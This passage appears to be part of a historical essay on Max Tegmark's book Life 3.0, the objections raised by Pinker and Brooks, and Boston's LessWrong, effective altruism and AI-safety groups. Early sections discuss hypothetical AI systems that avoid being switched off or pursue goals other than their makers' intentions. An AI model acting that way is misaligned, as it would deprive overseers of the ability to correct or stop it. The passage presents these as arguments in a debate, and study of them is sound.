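The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker rejected the second premise, first in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, a short 2015 essay for the website Edge, and at more length in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He argued that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end and does not come with any particular end. In his view, people who expect a clever machine to seize power are projecting the psychology of ambitious males onto it. Evolution produced that psychology through competition, whereas engineers design machines. Pinker joked that women are already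 a highly advanced form of intelligence without the urge to conquer.

Tegmark agrees that intelligence does not determine goals. In *Friendly AI*, he replies with the example of a simple computer game in which a robot's only goal is to save sheep from a wolf. The robot has no built-in survival instinct, but it has a reason to avoid bombs because it can save no more sheep if it runs into one. It also has a reason to explore, and to pick up a potion that makes it faster and a gun to shoot the wolf. Russell made the same point in *Human Compatible* (2019) with a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off.

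The reply works against the claim that only evolved creatures would seek safety and resources, but less well against Pinker's other objection, which concerns the third and fourth premises. He found it absurd that people could be brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI yet foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, or that the AI could master the physical world yet misunderstand a simple request. In his view, intelligence includes balancing conflicting aims and grasping what a speaker means. He also expected engineers to build in safeguards during development, as they do with other machines.

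Pinker's point about misunderstanding addresses only the first of Tegmark's three problems. A machine may know exactly what its makers meant and still pursue something else, as people do with the "goals" of evolution. His point about testing is harder to answer by reasoning alone. It holds only if tests reveal a system's goals while people can still correct them, and if companies in a race wait for the results. Krakovna doubted that companies would take even simple precautions.

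### Brooks's objection

Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor of robotics at MIT and a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, mainly disputed the fourth premise. In *Artificial Intelligence Is a Tool, Not a Threat* (2014), he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI being developed in the next few hundred years. Tegmark's argument doesn't depend on malevolence, but the timescale matters to it because research on controlling superintelligence can wait if superintelligence is centuries away.

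In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), Brooks explained why he thought others expected advanced AI too soon. If a person can say that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park, we can safely assume they also know roughly how far a frisbee flies and whether it is edible. A program that produced the same caption in 2017 had none of this knowledge, but observers credited it with the general competence a person would need for the task. Brooks also objected to stories in which a superintelligence suddenly appears in an otherwise unchanged world. He argued that less capable machines would come first, and that people would adapt to them and change the technology along the way.

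Tegmark answered that the problem of goals might take a long time to solve, so it was safest to begin before anyone knew the deadline. That argument is reasonable if the deadline might be decades away. It would be much weaker if the deadline were certainly centuries away, but hardly anyone could justify such certainty in 2017, and progress since then has made Brooks's timescale look less plausible. His expectation of intermediate machines has proved more accurate, since researchers have had a long series of weaker systems to study.

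### How far the water has risen

*Life 3.0* uses a picture from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1997 compared human skills to a landscape and the progress of computers to a rising flood. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and social interaction, locomotion and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. Tegmark singled out the design of AI as the critical height, because once the water reaches it, machines can improve machines, which until then is done by people. *AI: The Great Flood* (Thompson, 2023) reproduces both Moravec's passage and Tegmark's addition.

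In a 2017 passage quoted by SuperSummary, Tegmark already rated machines "good or excellent" at theorem proving. They could do far more by November 2026, when an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

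AI can now do most programming too. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026). Its engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work. AI has also begun to take on some AI design. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. People still led most of the work, so this falls short of Tegmark's tipping point.

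These are all skills a machine can exercise on a computer, unlike hand-eye coordination. Brooks, who began programming robot arms at Stanford in 1977, wrote that he could pull his car keys from his pocket without looking but would not let a robot near that pocket any time soon. He was still sceptical in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), arguing that developers who train robots on videos of human hands leave out the sense of touch.

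### Reviews and readers

Most reviewers liked the book's clarity more than its forecasts. Rose found it lucid and especially admired its explanation of how circuits or brains can produce thought, but pointed out that many computer scientists fiercely resisted the idea of a superintelligence running amok. Publishers Weekly noted that Tegmark called for research on controlling superintelligent machines while admitting that control might be almost impossible. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in *We are ignoring the AI apocalypse* (Gulf News, reprinted from The Guardian), was more concerned that politicians were ignoring AI, which had not been a major issue in any election campaign.

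Some of the warmest support came from people close to the institute. Russell, an FLI adviser who had received its largest grant for a single project, wrote in Nature that he was unlikely to disagree strongly with the book's premise. Musk, who had paid for the grants, recommended the book. Barack Obama, who had no such connection, included the book among his favourites of 2018.

The book spent two weeks on the general New York Times bestseller list, which is good for popular science but not exceptional. Tegmark also asked readers what future they wanted, and *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports answers from 14,866 people. That is a large response to a questionnaire attached to a book, though people who seek out such a survey are unlikely to be typical of the public. Rose was annoyed to find the website full of promotional material. In 2026, a reviewer at the blog I'd Rather Be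 Writing found the book a bit dated but useful as a reminder that debates about superintelligence are much older than ChatGPT.

### From cosmology to machine learning

Tegmark had made his name by analysing maps of galaxies and the afterglow of the Big Bang. In the years around the book's publication, he moved his research at MIT to machine learning. 80,000 Hours' *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work on AI* presents the change as the result of a personal vow. He had also been impressed in 2014 by a DeepMind program learning the arcade game *Breakout*, in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. The program played very badly at first, then found a highly effective technique that none of its makers had thought of.

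Tegmark came to AI research through physics. In 2016, he and Henry Lin, a Harvard student, asked why neural networks succeed with so few adjustable numbers when so many patterns are possible in principle. They argued that the patterns found in nature are unusually simple. These patterns often have symmetries, for example, and split into parts that each depend on only a few quantities.

AI Feynman, which Tegmark developed with the MIT graduate student Silviu-Marian Udrescu and released in 2019, exploits this simplicity. It performs symbolic regression, which means finding a formula that fits a table of numbers. Trying every possible formula soon becomes hopeless as the formulas grow longer, so the program breaks a hard problem into easier ones. Newton's law of gravity shows how. The program receives many values of the force *F* between two masses, along with the nine quantities on which it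 depends, but not the formula itself:

*F* = *G m*₁*m*₂ / [(*x*₂ − *x*₁)² + (*y*₂ − *y*₁)² + (*z*₂ − *z*₁)²]

The program first compares units. Both sides of a physical equation must have the same units, so the program can replace the nine quantities with six ratios. It then trains a neural network to imitate the data and uses the network to run tests that the original table does not allow. If adding the same amount to two inputs leaves the output unchanged, only the difference between them matters. Two such discoveries reduce the six inputs to four. Another test shows that the masses and the distances contribute separate factors. The program can now solve each factor separately, and it finds a simple polynomial after taking the reciprocal of the distance factor.

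Udrescu and Tegmark tested the program on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. It recovered all of them, whereas the best earlier publicly available software recovered 71. On a harder set of 20 equations from more advanced textbooks, it recovered 90%, compared with 15% for the earlier software. These results are impressive, but the tests favoured the program, because the researchers generated the data from known formulas and textbook physics is full of the regularities that the program looks for. A second version in 2020 handled noisy data much better.

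Tegmark saw a use for this in AI safety. A neural network stores what it has learned in a mass of numbers that nobody can read. If a program could turn that knowledge into a formula or ordinary computer code, people could inspect it, and perhaps prove that it would behave properly in situations they had never tested. He called the goal "intelligible intelligence". It would help with one of the difficulties in *Life 3.0*, since people can more easily check whether a machine has adopted the right goals if they can read them. However, there may be no description of what a large language model knows that is as short as the law of gravity, which fits on one line. His group has since extended the approach beyond physics. In 2024 it introduced a method that rewrites small trained networks as Python code, and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, whose parts people can plot as curves and often convert into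 formulas.

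## LessWrong meetups, the Citadel house and effective altruism groups

People near Boston who wanted to discuss superintelligence in person could choose from several groups, most of them older than Tegmark's book. The LessWrong meetups were the first and had run since 2009, according to Rebecca Baron and Taymon Beal, two local organisers who reviewed the city's 2018 effective altruism activities. The effective altruism groups at the universities started a few years later, and by 2018 they had become the main way people joined the community.

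### Sunday afternoons

In late 2012 the LessWrong group met on the first and third Sundays of the month in a classroom at MIT. A year later it met every week and also used Citadel, which had opened in September 2013. According to *Boston* (2014), a notice for a meeting that February, the group met at MIT on the second and fourth Sundays and at Citadel on the others. Members arrived at 2:00 and chatted until 2:30, when someone gave a talk or led an activity for 30 to 60 minutes. They then discussed it, often in smaller groups, and went to dinner.

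AI was one topic among many. The February speaker defended "the Cathedral", which is what neoreactionaries, a group of anti-democratic bloggers, called the universities and newspapers they blamed for progressive opinion. Other meetings covered habit training or sleeping in several short stretches a day. In September 2013 a speaker gave a half-hour introduction to AI as an existential risk. On 1 December Tegmark gave a talk at Citadel called "The future of life: a cosmic perspective", three months before the earliest date given for the institute's founding.

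Even Krakovna had not joined because of AI. Writing on LessWrong as Vika, she said she was one of the members who cared much less about "friendly AI", the site's older term for AI that is safe for humanity, than about improving their reasoning. She added that such people were still welcome. People came to improve themselves and heard the argument about AI in conversation, so the group recruited for AI safety indirectly.

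Citadel made those conversations much more frequent. Krakovna had proposed the house at a meetup after visiting a similar one in New York and feeling envious. It had seven bedrooms on two floors, joined by a spiral staircase, and large common areas where residents kept running into each other. The residents held weekly sessions on techniques such as goal factoring, which means working out what purposes an activity serves and whether something else would serve them better. Once a week, each resident could award a gem from the house vault to someone who had helped with a task or tried something new. They chose gems over poker chips because chips felt too much like money.

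The house also hosted meetings on AI safety, machine learning and writing, and a weekly productivity check-in called the Order of the Sphex. Many members were interested in effective altruism, and a significant fraction gave away a tenth of their income, avoided meat for ethical reasons, or did both.

Boston also had a more technical series, the local MIRIx workshops, which Janos Kramar organised, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Janos Kramar*. Kramar had a master's degree in statistics from Harvard. MIRI reimbursed the expenses of MIRIx workshops, which were held outside Berkeley. They could be as simple as a few friends reading MIRI's papers, working at whiteboards and going out to dinner. MIRI paid partly because it wanted to find researchers to hire, so a successful workshop might well lead a member to leave Boston.

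### How Citadel closed

Krakovna admitted that she was overexcited and biased about the house, which lasted until 2017. She had loved mathematics camps and a rationality workshop, but those had always ended, and this time she saw "no obvious reason for it to end".

Accounts of the closure differ. Baron and Beal blamed "bureaucratic crossfire between the landlord and the municipal housing authorities". In a LessWrong discussion during the pandemic, one commenter wrote that the residents had been evicted in late 2016 or 2017. Another replied that they had negotiated an early end to the lease so that the landlord could make repairs, and a third answer disputed that. Nobody in the discussion settled the point, but if the authorities demanded repairs that the landlord could not make with people living there, some residents could have seen a negotiated departure as an eviction.

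Two attempts to replace the house failed. One produced a smaller house, the Sunshine Regiment Treefort, which lasted a year and never had the same culture. The Sunday meetings had already become less frequent. *Meetup : Meta Meetup*, a notice from Citadel's later years, lists only three meetings a month: one Sunday at the house, one Sunday at MIT and one Wednesday evening. By the end of 2018, Baron and Beal described the community around Citadel as defunct.

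Beal started a monthly meetup for readers of Slate Star Codex, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander that was popular with rationalists. It lost momentum after two meetings, but Evan Hefner revived it. In the last round of meetups that Alexander encouraged readers around the world to hold before the pandemic, Boston's drew 140 people, more than any other city's. By 2020 a group house in Cambridge was running LessWrong meetups again. Boston still had plenty of people who would come to a single meetup, but it no longer had a house where they met several times a week. Krakovna had come to know Tegmark and Tallinn through those frequent meetings.

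### Harvard, MIT and the dinners

Students founded Harvard College Effective Altruism in 2012, and at first did little more than meet occasionally to discuss ideas. *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?*, by Scott and Wall-Feng in The Harvard Crimson, quotes a 2014 blog post by the group's co-president, Ben Kuhn, about the difficulty of recruiting. Kuhn thought that inviting people to work out how to do the most good sounded crazy, and concluded that his real mistake had been showing them he thought so. To attract members, the group turned to clever advertising and famous speakers.

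One of these speakers was Nick Bostrom, who came to Harvard on 4 September 2014 to talk about his new book, *Superintelligence*. The student group organised the event. Someone also posted it on LessWrong's list of meetups, explaining that it was not technically one but that most of the area's rationalists would be there. The Future of Life Institute's web page on the talk, *Nick Bostrom* (2014), includes photographs from the auditorium. All three groups advertised the lecture and could expect their regulars to come, so adding up their audiences would count many people more than once.

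The philosopher Peter Singer drew a much larger crowd. More than 1,500 people signed up for his talk on 12 April 2015, and the organisers had to book a second hall, according to the Harvard Political Review's *The New Social Movement of our Generation* (2015). Its author, one of the organisers, called the movement at Harvard "a resounding success by any measure". Singer spoke mainly about charity for the global poor. Existential risk received less attention. The week of events that followed included a film screening on the theme, and Tallinn had spoken to the group on another occasion.

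By 2018 four of Harvard's twelve graduate schools had active groups, as did the undergraduates, and an umbrella organisation coordinated them. One of its teams advised large donors. It was also designing a course on rationality and effective altruism for Steven Pinker to teach in 2020. Because Pinker had objected to the case for AI risk, one reader of the 2018 review hoped he would at least present both sides by then.

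MIT's group was younger and its activity had risen and fallen, but it was active in 2018. Other groups were more fragile. The Tufts group flourished around 2016 but collapsed when its founders graduated, and Baron's first attempt to revive it failed.

Julia Wise ran the main group for people who were not students. She worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the movement's central organisation, but held the group's dinners in her own time, and had done since before the movement was formally organised. In an invitation titled *Boston dinner/discussion*, Julia Wise and Jeff Kaufman (2015) told guests to bring friends and promised lifts to the subway because snow had buried the parking spaces. Wise cooked, answered newcomers' questions and let the guests talk about whatever they liked. Few came every month, but the dinners did not depend on students who would graduate. Kaufman, her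 husband, led the effective altruists at Google's Cambridge office, who helped to steer between $250,000 and $500,000 a year from an office fundraiser to charities recommended by GiveWell. None of this money was for AI, but it was more than the institute paid to Boston researchers in either of its grant rounds.

### Fellowships

The student groups relied increasingly on fellowships, which were selective discussion courses. Selecting applicants made the courses look desirable and let the organisers concentrate on the keenest students. In spring 2015, 67 people applied for the 24 places in Harvard's fellowship on philanthropy.

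The most influential course was the Arete Fellowship for undergraduates. Stephen Casper, a Harvard undergraduate, wrote most of its nine-week curriculum. Students read for about an hour a week and then met to discuss the reading. Casper wrote a personal acceptance letter to each Harvard fellow and tried to have dinner with each of them. By the end of 2018, MIT, Duke and the University of Houston had adopted the programme.

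Its results are hard to judge. At MIT 68% of the fellows finished, and 85% of those who answered the organisers' survey expressed interest in helping with the course or the group later. Baron and Beal warned of selection bias, because the survey did not include people who had dropped out. Even if every finisher answered, the 85% amounts to about 58% of those who started. Expressing interest is also much easier than running a reading group, and both universities found it difficult to move fellows into active roles. At Harvard so few people answered the survey that the organisers discarded the results, though many fellows joined other projects.

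The Agathon Career Fellowship, for graduate students, accepted 17 people, or 43% of applicants. Over four two-hour sessions, they worked through the career guide of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on high-impact careers, and coached one another in small groups. The course suited people about to choose a job, whereas an undergraduate convinced by Arete might have to wait three years to act on its ideas.

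### Conferences from 2016 to 2019

Local volunteers organised EAGxBoston at MIT on 30 April 2016, less than three months after their first planning meeting. Almost 200 people came. The organisers chose no theme, and one of several panels covered global catastrophic risks. In 2017 CEA held an EA Global conference in the city with help from local volunteers. That conference addressed AI more directly. Allan Dafoe spoke on "The AI Revolution and International Politics", according to a MIRI newsletter on the Future of Life Institute's website.

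The volunteers returned to MIT for EAGx Boston on 21 April 2018. *EAGx Boston 2018 Postmortem* reports that they spent about $3,400, bought 320 bagels for breakfast and ordered far too little lunch. All 144 places filled quickly. The organisers had expected students, but most attendees were working professionals who had heard of the event through CEA. The date, just before final exams, may have kept students away.

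The 2018 conference was therefore poorly suited to finding future AI researchers, and its programme also leaned towards other subjects. Taymon Beal later wrote that some attendees were surprised at how much of it concerned animal welfare. The organisers had not planned this; it depended on which speakers were available.

The conference helped the organisers more than it helped recruitment. Harvard's students had not helped run the 2016 event, and this was the first project the Harvard and MIT groups worked on together. Afterwards they took turns hosting monthly socials, and in November the leaders of the local groups went on a retreat that CEA paid for. For 2019 they planned a two-day conference at Harvard, with more time for attendees to meet one another.

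### How much of this concerned AI

In 2018 Harvard Law School's group ran a regular reading group on AI safety, and MIT's ran a technical one. The other regular activities were broader, and a student could attend dinners and conferences for a year and hear more about global health than about AI. The Arete course introduced effective altruism as a whole. Even the seven-week version that Scott and Wall-Feng describe from 2023 spent only one week on longtermism, the view that future people matter as much as those alive now.

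This changed soon after the period ended. Zazie Huml, who joined Harvard's undergraduate group and later sat on its board, recalled that at first it was "only focused on longtermism and AI". One member's memory is weak evidence, but the group's president also guessed that more of its people worked on AI than on any other problem. In 2018 the organisers would have struggled to build such a group, because its members would have had so little to do nearby.

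### "Almost no technical AI safety work"

Baron and Beal wrote that the area had "almost no technical AI safety work to speak of" and little work on AI strategy. The institute was the only nonprofit in Boston that explicitly belonged to effective altruism, and it did little research of its own. They thought MIT had fallen behind in machine learning because the most promising researchers went to Stanford and Berkeley. Many talented members of the community eventually left for jobs elsewhere, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area.

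The institute's grants support the first part of this verdict, since only one lead investigator in each round worked in the Boston area. The word "almost" is still accurate, because Tegmark had moved into machine learning by then and Krakovna had written her Harvard thesis on interpretable models. But their work did not amount to a local field that could employ graduates.

The claim about departures is harder to check, because Baron and Beal didn't say how many members there were or how many left. They did name some of the places Citadel's alumni went, including DeepMind's safety team, CFAR and the team that rebuilt the LessWrong website. These moves were hardly a loss for AI safety, since people went where the work was, but they hurt the local groups. Volunteers ran everything in their spare time, and student leaders left as soon as they had become good at it.

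### Five careers

Krakovna's career fits the verdict best. In the Future of Life Institute's *Victoria Krakovna*, she says that meeting AI researchers at the institute's events moved her thesis towards machine learning. She joined DeepMind after her doctorate. Because general AI did not yet exist, she thought her research might turn out to be very important or "absolutely useless". She was still a research scientist at DeepMind in March 2026, when she served on the programme committee of the *London Alignment Workshop* (2026).

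Kramar (spelled Kramár on LessWrong) took a similar route. He was at the University of Montreal by August 2016, when he and Krakovna attended a workshop on machine learning and AI safety in Berkeley, according to MIRI's *Research Workshops*. He has since published with Google DeepMind's interpretability team, most recently in June 2026. The Boston community deserves less credit for him than for Krakovna, because he had already been a visiting fellow at MIRI in 2010, before Citadel or the institute existed.

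Cullen O'Keefe, who came from the law school, led Harvard's umbrella group in 2018. He later worked on AI policy at OpenAI and then became director of research at the Institute for Law & AI.

Stephen Casper stayed in Cambridge and began a doctorate at MIT. His website lists talks on the limits of training AI systems with human feedback. It also lists press coverage of research on removing dangerous material from training data so that a model is harder to teach about bioweapons later.

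The physicist Steven Byrnes also stayed. He writes in *Who am I?* that he worked at Draper, a research laboratory in the Boston area, from 2015 until 2021. In March 2021 he began full-time research on the safety of artificial general intelligence, mainly through neuroscience. Grants funded his work at first, so he did not need a local employer. Such funding was much rarer when Krakovna finished her doctorate.

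These five are easy to trace because they went into AI. Someone who completed a fellowship and became a management consultant is harder to trace, and there were surely more people like that. The five careers show that the circle could lead to serious work on AI safety, but not how often it did.

### The pandemic and the push of 2021

The pandemic interrupted Wise's dinners and moved other events online. Harvard Effective Altruism lists two talks from an online series on AI alignment, which probably date from about this time. One covered predictions of when advanced AI will arrive, and the other covered the problem of giving a machine a measurable stand-in for what people want.

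Remote work also scattered the rationalists of Berkeley, and some of them asked whether the whole community should move. Advocates of Boston pointed to two great universities a few subway stops apart and a compact city where friends could live close together, but the hub did not move there. The obvious objection was that the institutions and the people were already in California. *Location Discussion Takeaways* estimates that at least 400 rationalists had lived in the Bay Area before the pandemic, so closely connected that no part of the group could leave without disrupting the rest.

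Organisers from outside Boston began to invest in its students. Before a September gathering in a Cambridge park, Scott Alexander wrote in *Boston Meetup This Sunday* (2021) that some rationalist and effective altruism leaders saw the city as a promising place to build a community. They especially wanted to expand the groups at Harvard and MIT, and he asked interested students to leave their names. Baron and Beal had identified the same strength in 2018, but had only volunteers to build on it.

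The shortage of local research eased a little the same year, when Dylan Hadfield-Menell joined MIT's faculty. He had been at the 2016 workshop with Krakovna and Kramar as a doctoral student at Berkeley, where Russell was one of his advisers. Students now had a professor in Cambridge who specialised in AI alignment, and Casper became one of his doctoral students. In 2022 students started the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment, and newcomers no longer had to come to the subject through effective altruism or LessWrong.
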